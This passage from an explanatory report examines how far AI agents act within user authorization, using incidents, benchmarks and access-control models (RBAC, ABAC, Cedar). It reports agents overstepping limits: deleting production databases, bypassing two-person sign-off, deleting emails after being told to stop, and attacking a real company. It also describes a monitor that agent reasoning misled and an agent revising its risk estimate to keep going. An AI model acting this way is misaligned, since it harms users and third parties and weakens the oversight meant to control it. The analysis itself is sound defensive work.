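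The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages such changes. The version it used works out what a database should look like by rebuilding the structure in a second, disposable "shadow" database. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without requiring confirmation. The agent entered the live database's address in place of the shadow database's address, and Prisma emptied all 22 tables. The agent then reported the loss and took the blame. The developer could recover or rebuild most of the data.

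These details come from one person's account, and they do not settle whether the model mistook the live database for a disposable one or put the right address in the wrong place. In either case, an enforcer with a list of live databases and a rule against using any of them as a shadow database could have blocked the call, because the call included the address. A rule based on the command's name might have let it through, since "migrate diff" sounds like a harmless comparison.

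Others have had similar losses. Ticong (2026) reported in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* that an agent had already deleted a live database at the company PocketOS. Madden describes a case in which a request about one field ended with 87 tables deleted because a settings file pointed at the production database.

### Establishing the environment without relying on the agent

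The agent's confidence is a poor basis for a policy, even when it is sincere. Suppose the clinic's agent is 95 per cent sure that it is working on the test copy, and deleting the folder is harmful only on the live system. The remaining 5 per cent chance of harm is about five times the threshold of 1/101, so the enforcer should block the call.

An agent trying to finish its task may also adjust its estimate of how likely its target is to be real. When Anthropic's researchers paused a replay and asked Mythos 5 for that estimate, it answered 5 per cent. They asked why it was going ahead despite that chance. It replied that 5 had been a lazy hedge and lowered the figure to 1 to 2 per cent or less.

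An enforcer that reads the agent's reasoning can make the same mistake. Anthropic ran one of its language-model monitors over the Mythos 5 incident after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because it took the agent's repeated statements that everything was simulated as evidence that the activity was allowed. When the researchers removed the reasoning and kept only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

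The fact has to come from somewhere else, possibly from the system that the action would change. Madden, who leads the engineering team behind Prisma, describes a new version that needs no shadow database and marks each database with the version of its structure. Every planned change includes the version it starts from, and the tool won't run it on a database with a different marker. Madden presents this as protection against a wrong address, but it works only if the two databases are at different versions. The clinic's test copy mirrors the live system, so both would have the same marker, and a change meant for one would run on the other. The clinic would need a marker that identifies the live system as live and that the agent can't edit. Madden also concedes that no tool can stop an agent with the database's credentials from connecting to it directly.

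A label that a person writes in advance can also be wrong. In Anthropic's tests, the prompts falsely stated that there was no internet access, and an enforcer configured with the same statement would have repeated the error. It would have been safer to give the enforcer a list of the machines in the exercise and have it block connections to anything else. It would then block an unfamiliar machine without having to determine whether the internet was real.

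The same approach works for several of the six mechanisms. The harness can report whether a person will review a call, so the agent doesn't have to infer it from a user's remark about being away. Software can count the recipients of an email and check whether a backup exists. Harm intensity is harder to assess because someone or something has to read the content.

Even a correct label would not have stopped Claude Opus 4.7, which had already worked out that its target was a real company. When Anthropic's researchers replayed that incident with more proof that the company was real, the share of replays in which the model acted against it fell only from 69 to 67 per cent. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the share to 23 per cent, and in almost all of those replays the model only read information and changed nothing. An explicit prohibition in the user's turn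 cut the share to zero.

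## How can anyone tell what the user authorized?

An explicit prohibition from the user stopped Claude Opus 4.7's attacks in Anthropic's replays, but few requests include one. Users mostly name the result they want and leave the agent to work out which steps are acceptable. Anyone checking the agent has to work that out too.

### Ability, usefulness and permission

Suppose the clinic's server is nearly full and a staff member asks the agent, "which folders could we delete?" The agent's account has the rights to delete the 2019 folder, and deleting it would help the user free space. But the user asked for a list and has not permitted any deletion. A task's authorization scope is what the user has permitted the agent to do. Here it covers looking through the folders and reporting on them.

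An overeager agent takes actions because they are useful, even if the user didn't authorize them. An access control system can also allow unauthorized actions if it checks only whether the agent has the necessary access. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident from December 2025 in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. This access let it bypass the two-person sign-off normally required for changes to live systems. The agent deleted and recreated the environment, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The engineer had that access because of their job, so it was no guide to what this bug fix required.

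An agent can also overstep without doing any damage. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, imagine a user, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns its suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few messages. Emily finds that she has lost nothing important. Zhang and colleagues use the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, to argue that the agent has still done something wrong.

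Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of US law, agency arises when two people agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. Zhang and colleagues consider staying within the assigned scope the agent's most basic duty, so exceeding it is a breach even if no harm follows. An estate agent who sells a client's house without permission has breached that duty, however good the price. Counting harmless oversteps also has a practical benefit, because an agent that deletes promotions without permission may do the same with contracts, and a user who waits for harm will find out too late.

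The law also offers a way to decide what the scope is. Under the *Restatement*, an agent has actual authority to take an action, including one the principal only implied, if it reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants it. Open Casebook, a collection of online legal textbooks, gives the example of a request to repair a car's brakes. The request lets the mechanic decide which socket to use and which way to turn it, but it does not authorize the mechanic to open a laboratory and develop new braking technology. Ordering the parts falls somewhere in between. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares this doctrine of implied authority with the problem of value alignment in computer science, since both deal with instructions that leave most of the job unspecified.

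*AI Agents are not ready* accepts that AI agents have the features agency law was developed to govern, but finds the analogy hard to sustain. One difficulty is that the legal definition of agency requires the agent to consent. A language model can't take on a legal duty or pay damages for breaching one. The test of reasonable belief is still useful for judging an agent's conduct because it depends on what the user communicated, not on the user's private wishes.

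### Measuring how often agents overstep

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, AuthorizationBench, to measure overstepping separately from harm. They describe each task by an authorization contract with three parts:

A = (I, C, O)

I is the user's instruction, C is a list of completion criteria, and O is a list of actions outside the user's authorization. A run completes the task if it meets at least one criterion in C, and it oversteps if it includes at least one action in O. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum. The agent completes the task by finding the right fix, but it also oversteps by posting a reply that contains sensitive code from the user's account.

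The contracts come from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. Zhang and colleagues used models to turn these into working tasks and to write 242 variations, for a total of 286 tasks. Each task puts pressure on the agent. For example, the permitted route may take more steps than a forbidden shortcut, an urgent item may fall just outside the task, or someone without authority may argue that the forbidden action is reasonable. Some tasks contain malicious instructions instead. The test environment never blocks an overstep and always leaves a permitted way to finish. If the agent contacts the simulated user, the user replies but refuses any action on the forbidden list.

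They ran every task with four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3), two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses. The agents overstepped in 19.2 per cent of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent across the 24 combinations and depended on both the model and the harness. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5 per cent of runs in one harness and 18.9 per cent in another.

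| Comparison | Share of runs with an overstep |
|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| Malicious instructions or ordinary pressure (87 matched pairs of tasks) | 17.6% or 23.5% |
| Overstep causes direct harm or does not (91 matched pairs) | 17.9% or 20.8% |
| Agent consulted the user before completing the task or did not | 14.0% or 21.6% |

Reasoning effort made little difference overall, but two models' rates moved in opposite directions. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0 to 13.9 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2 to 19.6 per cent. More reasoning may help one model recognise a limit and lead another to justify exceeding it, but the experiment doesn't show why the models differ.

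Because the rate was higher under ordinary pressure, a defence against prompt injection would leave much of the problem in place. The comparison may still understate the danger from attackers, because the benchmark's malicious instructions were fixed in advance, while a real attacker can keep trying until one works.

The difference between harmful and harmless oversteps was too small to rule out chance. If agents were mainly avoiding harm, the gap should have been much larger. A test that looked only for damage would miss 36.6 per cent of the runs with an overstep, because those runs came from tasks without direct harm. A test of whether agents finish their work would also miss oversteps, since 19.1 per cent of the completed runs included one. Some agents overstepped and still failed the task. When a user asked for a quarterly target figure that was in the agent's workspace, Gemini 3.8 Flash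 searched the home directory outside the workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps.

Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an overstep in one of them. Every task in the benchmark is based on a known failure and includes something that encourages the agent to repeat it, so agents probably overstep less often in ordinary work. But the benchmark counts only the oversteps on its lists, so it may have missed others.

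### Does it help if the agent asks first?

The difference between 14.0 and 21.6 per cent is a correlation, so it does not show that making agents ask more questions would keep them within their authority. In Zhang and colleagues' study, each agent chose whether to ask, and whatever made it cautious enough to ask might have kept it within its authority anyway. A task whose limits are easy to notice also gives an agent reason both to ask and to hold back. The difference remained after adjusting for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, but that adjustment does not account for differences between tasks in the same area.

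In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both asked a question and overstepped, every question came after the first overstep and so could not have prevented it. Counting those 214 as runs where the agent did not ask would widen the gap to 4.9 against 25.2 per cent. But that would exaggerate the difference, because an agent that oversteps at its second step has had almost no time to ask.

A better test would choose at random which agents have to ask before they act. It would also need real users, because the simulated user never grants anything on the forbidden list. Asking before a forbidden action therefore always gets the answer that keeps the agent within what the user authorized.

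### Can the boundary be fixed case by case?

AuthorizationBench assumes that somebody can list, for each task, what the user did not permit. This is easy for many actions. For example, a user who wants help with an error has not agreed to publish confidential code. A human reviewer and the model that judged the runs agreed on whether a run matched the list in 97 of 100 sampled runs, but the list itself could still be wrong about what a user would want.

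In one of the three disagreements, a performer asks an AI agent to send the dates of some shows to a booking agent. The contract forbids sending the full export, which includes guest lists and access codes. The AI agent sends the dates along with the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The human reviewer thought the extra details went beyond permission to send dates, while the model judge treated them as useful background. A model that approves an agent's actions as it works has to interpret consent in the same way and can misread it.

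In one type of deliberately unclear task, a phrase in the instruction has two plausible meanings, and the simulated user intends only one. Under the contract, an agent that acts on the other meaning oversteps. Under the *Restatement*'s test, it might have had actual authority, because it could reasonably have believed that was what the user wanted. Whether it was reasonable to act without asking would depend on the stakes. An agent can guess what colour a chart should be, but it should ask which of two patients' records to delete.

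A contract can define what the user authorized well enough to catch clear violations, which is mostly how AuthorizationBench uses it, but it is less reliable in borderline cases. The simulated user also has one fixed intention, while real people, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, change their minds, negotiate, and respond to how the agent phrases the question.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Sometimes the user states the boundary clearly and the agent crosses it anyway. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts about it. The request included the words "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began deleting messages in bulk. Yue asked what it was doing, told it not to do that, and three minutes after the first message wrote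 "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. Wang and colleagues report that it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails by then.

Yue had tried the same instruction on a small "toy" inbox, where it worked. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary so the text still fits into the model. According to Yue, the summary left out the instruction to wait. Yue called it a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*).

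The agent was able to delete messages, and deleting them served the goal of a tidier inbox, but Yue had explicitly refused permission. The refusal failed because it existed only as text in the conversation, where the harness could drop it and the model could disregard it. Wang and colleagues describe a prohibition typed into a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against others, not a boundary it cannot cross. An enforcer that kept the restriction outside the conversation could have held every deletion until Yue confirmed it, even after the model had lost the instruction. It could also have let Yue's later messages withdraw all permission to act.

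### Rules that users write themselves

Users could set such restrictions in advance, as standing rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 11 actions that the day's stated goals required and seven that went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

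The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model reviewed the actions first, allowed eight and passed ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

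| Permission design | Overreaching actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| User decides on every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model reviews first | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User writes rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was still statistically reliable compared with the first group, but not the second. The rules led to fewer prompts than deciding on every action, but the reduction in total time was too small to be sure of.

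The main reason is that most of the rules left the decision to the participants. Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". The "ask" rules sent 199 overreaching actions back to the participants, who approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow", and the "never" rules stopped 31.

Broad categories explain part of this. A rule against spending money would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the airport ride that the task required. But every action involving private information was an overreach, so "never" would have stopped them all without hindering the task. Even so, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They couldn't have known what would come up that day, so keeping the decision open was understandable.

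People who had written rules agreed to 66.8 per cent of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40.3 per cent in the group that decided on every action. Those who had chosen "never" did not see the corresponding prompts, so the people answering were more permissive. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the share of all overreaching actions that ran was also higher in the group with rules, at 60.4 per cent. Yan's experiment does not show why, but perhaps having written a rule made people feel they had already been careful. Participants also had nothing real to lose, and most finished quickly, so they may have been freer with permission than they would be with their own money and messages.

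Yan defines "overreach" by the day's stated goals, but a user can permit more than those goals require. All 31 rule-writers who saw a prompt about calling the airport to confirm the flight approved the call, and many people would consider it helpful. The approved actions therefore did not violate the users' permission, but they show that asking the user often widens a task's scope instead of preserving it. AuthorizationBench cannot show this effect because its simulated user always refuses.

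Participants' wishes also changed. Before the day began, they said whether the agent should ever take certain actions. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule later prompted a participant about an overreaching action they had said the agent should never take. Participants approved 24 of these actions. It isn't obvious which answer an authorization contract should record as the user's intent.

### Overstepping and needless questions

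Wang and colleagues classified 695 failures reported outside experiments, drawn from two public databases. In 261 of them (37.6 per cent), the system went beyond what the user understood the current task to include. One journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. In another 44 incidents, permission that a user had given for one purpose gradually extended to others, as with Kiro. The first category is broad, and 170 of its 261 cases involved systems with little autonomy, such as an image generator that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot.

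*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 reports of an agent handling a task in a way its user did not expect.

| Type of failure | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Agent took on work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Agent took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Agent asked when it should have proceeded | 1.2% |

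There are almost ten reports of the first two types for each report of a needless question. These are shares of complaints, not of runs, so they don't show that overstepping is ten times as common. People are more likely to write a post about a deleted folder than about an unnecessary prompt. When Mittal and colleagues showed failures of each type to 73 experienced users, the users rated needless questions among the least serious, at 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. The order of the failures on Reddit also did not correlate with how many of these users had experienced each one. Wang and colleagues included an incident only if it had caused a failure or harm, so it is unsurprising that they have no category for needless questions.

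These sources therefore don't show how often agents ask needless questions, and developers who rely on complaints will hear mostly about agents that asked too little. Needless questions may still be worth asking. If a question does as little harm as a wrong block did in the deletion example, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance that the user will refuse is above about 1 per cent, so as many as 99 questions in 100 could be needless. This calculation assumes that users read every question, which becomes less true as questions multiply and users develop approval fatigue, the habit of agreeing without reading.

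### What the user's intent cannot settle

In the clinic's Pair C, one user ordered a deletion and the other asked for a list, so knowing what each user wants is enough to tell the cases apart. But often the user has not decided. Someone who asks the agent to "tidy the patient records" may have no view on whether to delete duplicates until the agent asks. If a model generates a policy from that request, the policy will either have the same gap or fill it with the model's guess. Common sense can rule out some interpretations, which is why the student did not need to write that a professional headshot should not change her race, but it doesn't tell an agent how many years of records a clinic wants to keep.

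Users also write things they don't mean. If a staff member types "delete the 2019 folder" but means 2009, an agent that deletes the 2019 folder is doing what it has good reason to think the user wants. An enforcer that compares the call with the request will find that they match. It could catch the mistake only with information from outside the request, such as the fact that three colleagues opened the 2019 folder this morning.

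A request can also be clear, sincere and harmful. Suppose a staff member really wants the agent to email a test result to K. Lee, the patient's employer. The agent would be within the scope its user gave it, but the staff member had no right to give that permission, because the patient's privacy was at stake. *AI Agents and the Law* points out that computer science has paid too little attention to third parties, who are central to the law of agency. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list while testing what a booking system would let it do, and then could not restore the stranger's place. Its user could not have consented on the stranger's behalf. The clinic needs some rules that apply no matter what the user wants, covering who may see a test result and who may delete a record.

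## What can rules based on roles and attributes express, and what do they miss?

Organizations had rules about who may read a test result or delete a record long before they had AI agents. Many of these rules use either role-based access control (RBAC), which attaches permissions to jobs, or attribute-based access control (ABAC), which decides each request from facts about the requester, the object and the circumstances. Both are static policies, meaning that people write them in advance, but an ABAC rule can still allow a request one day and deny it the next if the facts it uses have changed.

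### Permissions attached to jobs

Role-based access control (RBAC) began with the shared computer systems of the 1970s. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) sets out a family of formal models for it. An administrator creates a role for each job, gives the role its permissions and assigns people to roles. When a nurse leaves, the administrator removes one assignment instead of looking for every file the nurse could open. This saves work because an organization's jobs usually change less often than the people who do them.

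People can hold several roles without using all of them at once. In a session, which might be one window on a screen, a user activates some of their roles, and the session has only the permissions of those roles. Let UA be the set of (user, role) pairs the administrator has assigned, PA the set of (permission, role) pairs, and roles(s) the set of roles active in session s. The access check is

allow(s, p) if and only if (p, r) ∈ PA for at least one role r in roles(s),

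and the user of session s may activate a role r only if (user(s), r) ∈ UA. A clinic employee who is both receptionist and records manager can leave the second role switched off during ordinary work. A slip at the front desk then can't delete a folder.

Sandhu and colleagues treat users as people for simplicity, but they note that a user could also be an autonomous agent such as a robot. The clinic could therefore register its agent as a user and start each task in a session with only the roles the task needs. In the basic model, however, users choose which roles to activate. An overeager agent could activate the records manager role as soon as a deletion seemed useful, so the harness or a member of staff would have to choose its roles instead.

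The fuller models add hierarchies and constraints. In a hierarchy, a senior role inherits the permissions of a junior one, so a physician can do whatever a health-care provider can, and a primary-care physician can do whatever a physician can. Constraints rule out certain combinations. The best known is separation of duties. For example, nobody may be both purchasing manager and accounts payable manager, because one person could order goods from a fake supplier and pay the bill.

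Sandhu and colleagues warn that separation of duties breaks down when one person has two user accounts. Agents create a similar problem even when each person has only one. If the purchasing manager and the accounts payable manager each use an agent, and both agents read the same malicious invoice, one attacker may be able to influence both halves of the payment.

### Why roles multiply

Suppose the clinic gives its agent a single "office assistant" role. If the role includes permission to send test results and delete folders, the check allows all six of the clinic's situations. If the role lacks those permissions, the check blocks all six. Either way, both cases in each pair get the same result.

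The administrator could narrow the permissions. In Sandhu and colleagues' model, a permission can cover anything from a whole network to one field of one record. A permission to delete folders only on the test copy would separate the cases in Pair B, as long as the enforcer can determine which machine a call will reach. But it would also block the deletion the user ordered in Pair C, which is on the live system.

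For Pair A, the administrator would need a separate permission for each patient, such as "send this patient's results to this physician". A clinic with 5,000 patients would need at least 5,000 permissions and would have to change one whenever a patient changed doctors. The clinic's patient records already contain this information, so the role would be a second copy that somebody has to maintain by hand.

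Conditions are also hard to express with roles, because a session has all the permissions of its active roles, and activating another role can only add more. The administrator therefore can't build the rule "records managers may delete folders, but only when there is a backup and only during office hours" by combining a records manager role, a backup role and an office-hours role. The combination needs its own role. With k yes-or-no conditions, each job may need up to 2^k roles, so six jobs could require 48 roles with three conditions and 6,144 with ten.

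Administrators call this growth in the number of roles "role explosion". Few organizations would need a role for every combination, but Sandhu and colleagues already put the number of roles in large systems in the hundreds or thousands and called managing them a "formidable task". Somebody would also have to move the agent to another role whenever a circumstance changed, for example when a backup finished. That would remove the main advantage of roles, which is that they seldom change.

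RBAC also has no direct way to control a sequence of actions. Sandhu and colleagues give the example of a purchase request that must go through several steps before it becomes an order, and they leave such rules to other mechanisms. So a role that lets an agent read customer data and send email also lets it read the data and then leak it by email.

### Rules over attributes

ABAC replaces the list of roles with conditions. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define it as a method that evaluates attributes of the subject, the object, the requested operation and sometimes the environment against a policy. As a function, this is

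decision = f(subject, object, operation, environment),

where each input is a list of attributes and the decision is either "permit" or "deny". When the clinic's agent tries to email a test result, the subject is the agent, and its attributes might include which employee it is working for. The object is the test result, and one of its attributes is the patient it belongs to. The operation has to include the arguments of the call, since the recipient matters as much as the fact that the agent is sending an email. The environment covers general conditions such as the time of day. Whether a folder is on the live system is easiest to treat as an attribute of the folder.

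RBAC is the special case of ABAC in which f only looks up the subject's active roles in PA. ABAC can therefore express any policy that basic RBAC can. It also avoids role explosion, because a rule that depends on ten circumstances needs ten conditions instead of 1,024 versions of a role.

Two rules for the clinic might look like this in Cedar, an open-source policy language developed at Amazon:

```
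permit (
  principal == Agent::"office-assistant",
  action == Action::"sendResult",
  resource
) when {
  resource.patient.physicians.contains(context.recipient)
};

permit (
  principal == Agent::"office-assistant",
  action == Action::"deleteFolder",
  resource
) when {
  resource.system == "test" ||
  resource.lastBackup > resource.lastEdit
};
```

Cedar calls the subject the principal and the object the resource, and it uses "context" for other facts about the request. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits. Under the first rule, the agent may send a result only to the patient's own physicians. Checking only the recipient's job would not be enough, because the agent could then send the result to any doctor in the address book.

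The second rule allows the agent to delete a folder if it is on the test copy or if somebody has backed it up since its last edit (the two vertical bars mean "or"). The enforcer can check the backup condition by comparing two stored times, so it doesn't need a history of events.

| Pair | One office assistant role | The two Cedar rules | Facts needed to separate the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Recipient | Same answer | Different answers | The patient's physicians |
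| B. Environment | Same answer | Different answers | Which system the folder is on, and its last backup and edit |
| C. Request | Same answer | Same answer | Whether the user ordered the deletion |

Both cases in Pair C involve the same folder on the live system. If the folder has a current backup, the rule lets the agent delete it in both cases, including the one where the user only asked which folders could be deleted. If it has no current backup, the rule blocks the deletion in both cases, including the one where the user ordered it.

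### Where the attributes come from

An attribute rule can be correct and still give the wrong answer because an attribute is missing, out of date or false.

If a Cedar rule refers to an attribute that a folder doesn't have, evaluating the rule produces an error and Cedar skips it. Skipping a rule that permits something is safe, because Cedar denies the request unless another rule permits it, but skipping a rule that forbids something is dangerous. Suppose the clinic permits all deletions and adds a rule that forbids them when the folder's system is "live". The agent could then delete a live folder that has no label. Cedar's tools can detect such rules in advance if the clinic describes which attributes each kind of object has.

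Out-of-date attributes are harder to detect because they look the same as current ones. In the earlier example with 1,000 deletions, a flag for calls on the live system cut the enforcer's loss from 980 to 282. Suppose one in ten of the live calls has the wrong flag, and the errors affect harmful and harmless calls equally. On average, the enforcer then allows 1.8 more harmful deletions, which adds 180 to the loss, and blocks 8.2 fewer harmless ones, which subtracts 8.2. The loss rises to about 454. If more than about 41 per cent of the live calls had the wrong flag, the enforcer would do better to ignore the flag and block every deletion.

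The calculation assumes that the errors are random. If an attacker could change the flag on all the harmful calls so that they appeared to be running elsewhere, an enforcer that trusted the flag would have a loss of 2,082. That is slightly worse than the loss of 2,000 from allowing every deletion, and more than twice the loss from blocking them all. So using an attribute that an attacker can change may be worse than using none.

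At the clinic, the attacker might do this through the agent. Suppose the agent updates patients' contact details from incoming email. The attacker, posing as a patient, emails the clinic and names K. Lee as the patient's new physician. The agent updates the record, and the Cedar rule then permits it to send the test result to K. Lee. The enforcer has checked the right attribute and applied the rule correctly. To prevent this, the clinic would have to let only staff change the list of physicians, and only after confirming the change with the patient. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the label on the live system or the time of the last backup.

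### Who vouches for the purpose?

Pair C requires an attribute that describes why the agent is acting. Database researchers developed a form of access control for this, mainly to protect personal data. In the model of Byun and Li (2008), an organization attaches allowed and prohibited purposes to each piece of data. The purposes form a tree, in which "marketing" might include "marketing by email". Permission for a purpose extends to the narrower ones below it, while a prohibition extends to those and to the broader ones above it. The system releases the data only if the requester's access purpose falls under an allowed one and no prohibition covers it.

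The clinic could add a purpose to its deletion rule:

```
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"office-assistant",
  action == Action::"deleteFolder",
  resource
) unless {
  context has purpose &&
  context.purpose == "remove records"
};
```

In Cedar, a rule that forbids a request overrides any rule that permits it, so the agent could now delete a folder only when the purpose is "remove records" and the earlier conditions also hold. When a user asks which folders could be deleted, the purpose would be something like "answer a question", and the enforcer would block the deletion. The policy now treats the cases in Pair C differently, provided the purpose is correct.

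In Byun and Li's approach, users state their purpose, and the system checks whether their role and circumstances entitle them to it. This check would stop a receptionist from opening medical files for "research". It doesn't help with Pair C, where the same employee may ask about folders or order their deletion, because both purposes are legitimate for that role.

If the agent states the purpose, the rule adds little protection. An overeager agent that has decided to free up space will probably give "remove records" as its purpose, and that would be true. A digital signature would prove which agent made the statement but not that the user wanted the records removed. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), seeks public comment on how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, among other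 questions.

The user could state the purpose directly, perhaps by choosing it from a menu or pressing a "delete" button next to the folder. This is good evidence of what the user ordered, and neither the agent nor a malicious email can forge it if the agent can't control the menu or button. But people use agents so that they can write a request in ordinary language and leave the steps to the agent. If they had to choose a purpose for every consequential step, the agent would save them little work.

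The remaining option is for a person or a model to read the request and assign the purpose. Instructions planted in an email couldn't reach a separate model that sees only the user's words, but that model could still misread "can we clear out 2019?", and the Cedar rule would then enforce its mistake. A purpose attribute gives the enforcer a place to record what the user wanted, but a person or a model still has to interpret the request.

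### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes what happened. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It ran into a problem with a credential and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's hosting provider, Railway.

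To do this, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that gives a program access to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, but Railway's system also accepted it for deleting volumes. The agent sent one command, which deleted the live database and its volume-level backups within nine seconds. People were arriving to collect cars from Crane's customers, who no longer had records of the bookings. Crane spent the next day helping the customers rebuild their reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

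Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so "every token is effectively root", meaning it has unlimited power. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied that the company offered narrower tokens, including some limited to one project or one environment within it. Abdelwahab acknowledged that the token in this case had the broadest scope available and that Railway's process for creating tokens hadn't made the choice clear.

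A token limited to one project or environment might not have prevented the deletion. As Abdelwahab describes them, such tokens limit where a program may act but not which operations it may perform there. If the web domains belonged to the live service, a token for managing them would have needed access to the live environment, and it might still have been able to delete the volume. Crane's token needed a limit on operations, which a role provides. A "domain manager" role would allow adding and removing domains and nothing else. The check would have blocked the deletion regardless of the agent's task, its reasoning or which environment it thought it was in.

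An attribute rule could have failed here if it had allowed an agent to delete any volume with a recent backup, like the clinic's rule for folders. Crane writes that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so a check for a backup could have passed just before the deletion removed both. The attribute should have recorded whether a backup would survive the deletion. Railway did have separate disaster backups, and its chief executive told ABC News that the company restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

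Railway already had a rule that would have limited the damage. It waited 48 hours before erasing data when someone deleted a volume through its website. The agent used an older route that had no delay, so the protection failed Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement that the system check every access. Railway (2026) has since extended the delay to deletions by programs.

The agent also had written instructions, and afterwards it quoted one against running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for managing versions of code, and deleting a volume isn't a git command, so even strictly enforcing that rule wouldn't have blocked the call. The agent still wrote that it had violated the rule, and that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence of what caused it. But the instruction didn't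 stop the call, and Crane concluded that such instructions are advisory and that enforcement has to happen in the systems the agent uses.

### What fixed rules do well

The PocketOS case is a good argument for static rules, since a very simple one would have been enough. Managing web domains never requires deleting a database, so a rule could have blocked the deletion without anyone working out what the user wanted. Many permissions can be set this way, by leaving out operations that the job never needs.

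Static rules are also predictable. The enforcer always makes the same decision given the same attributes, so the clinic can test its policy before the agent starts work. Cedar was designed with this in mind and has no loops, so every check finishes. Analysis tools can also search for a request that a Cedar policy would wrongly permit instead of trying examples one at a time, which isn't possible with a language model.

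An attacker also can't get past a static enforcer with persuasive wording. The harmless-sounding description in AURA-Eval's customer list example would have no effect on the clinic's first Cedar rule, which doesn't depend on wording. To get around the rule, an attacker has to change the recorded list of physicians or find an action the rule doesn't cover, and the clinic can guard against both.

RBAC is easier to audit than ABAC. According to Sandhu and colleagues, a defining feature of a role is that an administrator can find its members and its permissions about equally easily. Unix groups lack this feature, because finding a group's permissions generally means searching the entire file system. ABAC has a similar drawback. An auditor can read the clinic's deletion rule in a few seconds, but to list the folders the agent could delete today, the auditor has to look up the attributes of every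 folder, and the list may be different tomorrow. An organization might reasonably use roles to set the outer limits of what an agent may do and attributes to decide cases within them.

Neither model prevents bad configuration. Sandhu and colleagues point out that RBAC supports least privilege but that a security officer can still give a role far too much power. Such mistakes are more dangerous with agents, because an agent looking for a way past an obstacle may well find and use unnecessary access that an employee might never notice. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that agents can try many paths to a goal and may use credentials that somebody has left unsecured.

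Strict rules also block useful work. If the clinic forbids its agent from deleting anything on the live system, employees have to remove old folders themselves.

### What standards bodies advise

Official guidance in 2026 has focused on identity, meaning how a system knows which agent is making a request and on whose behalf. Many users give an agent their own passwords or run it under their own account. In its blog post, NIST objects that this lets the agent impersonate the user, gives it everything the user can access, and makes it hard to tell afterwards which of them acted. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners similarly advise organizations to treat every agent as a distinct identity with tightly limited privileges.

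A separate identity lets an enforcer check both parties. The clinic could allow a call only if the agent and the employee it is working for both have the necessary permission:

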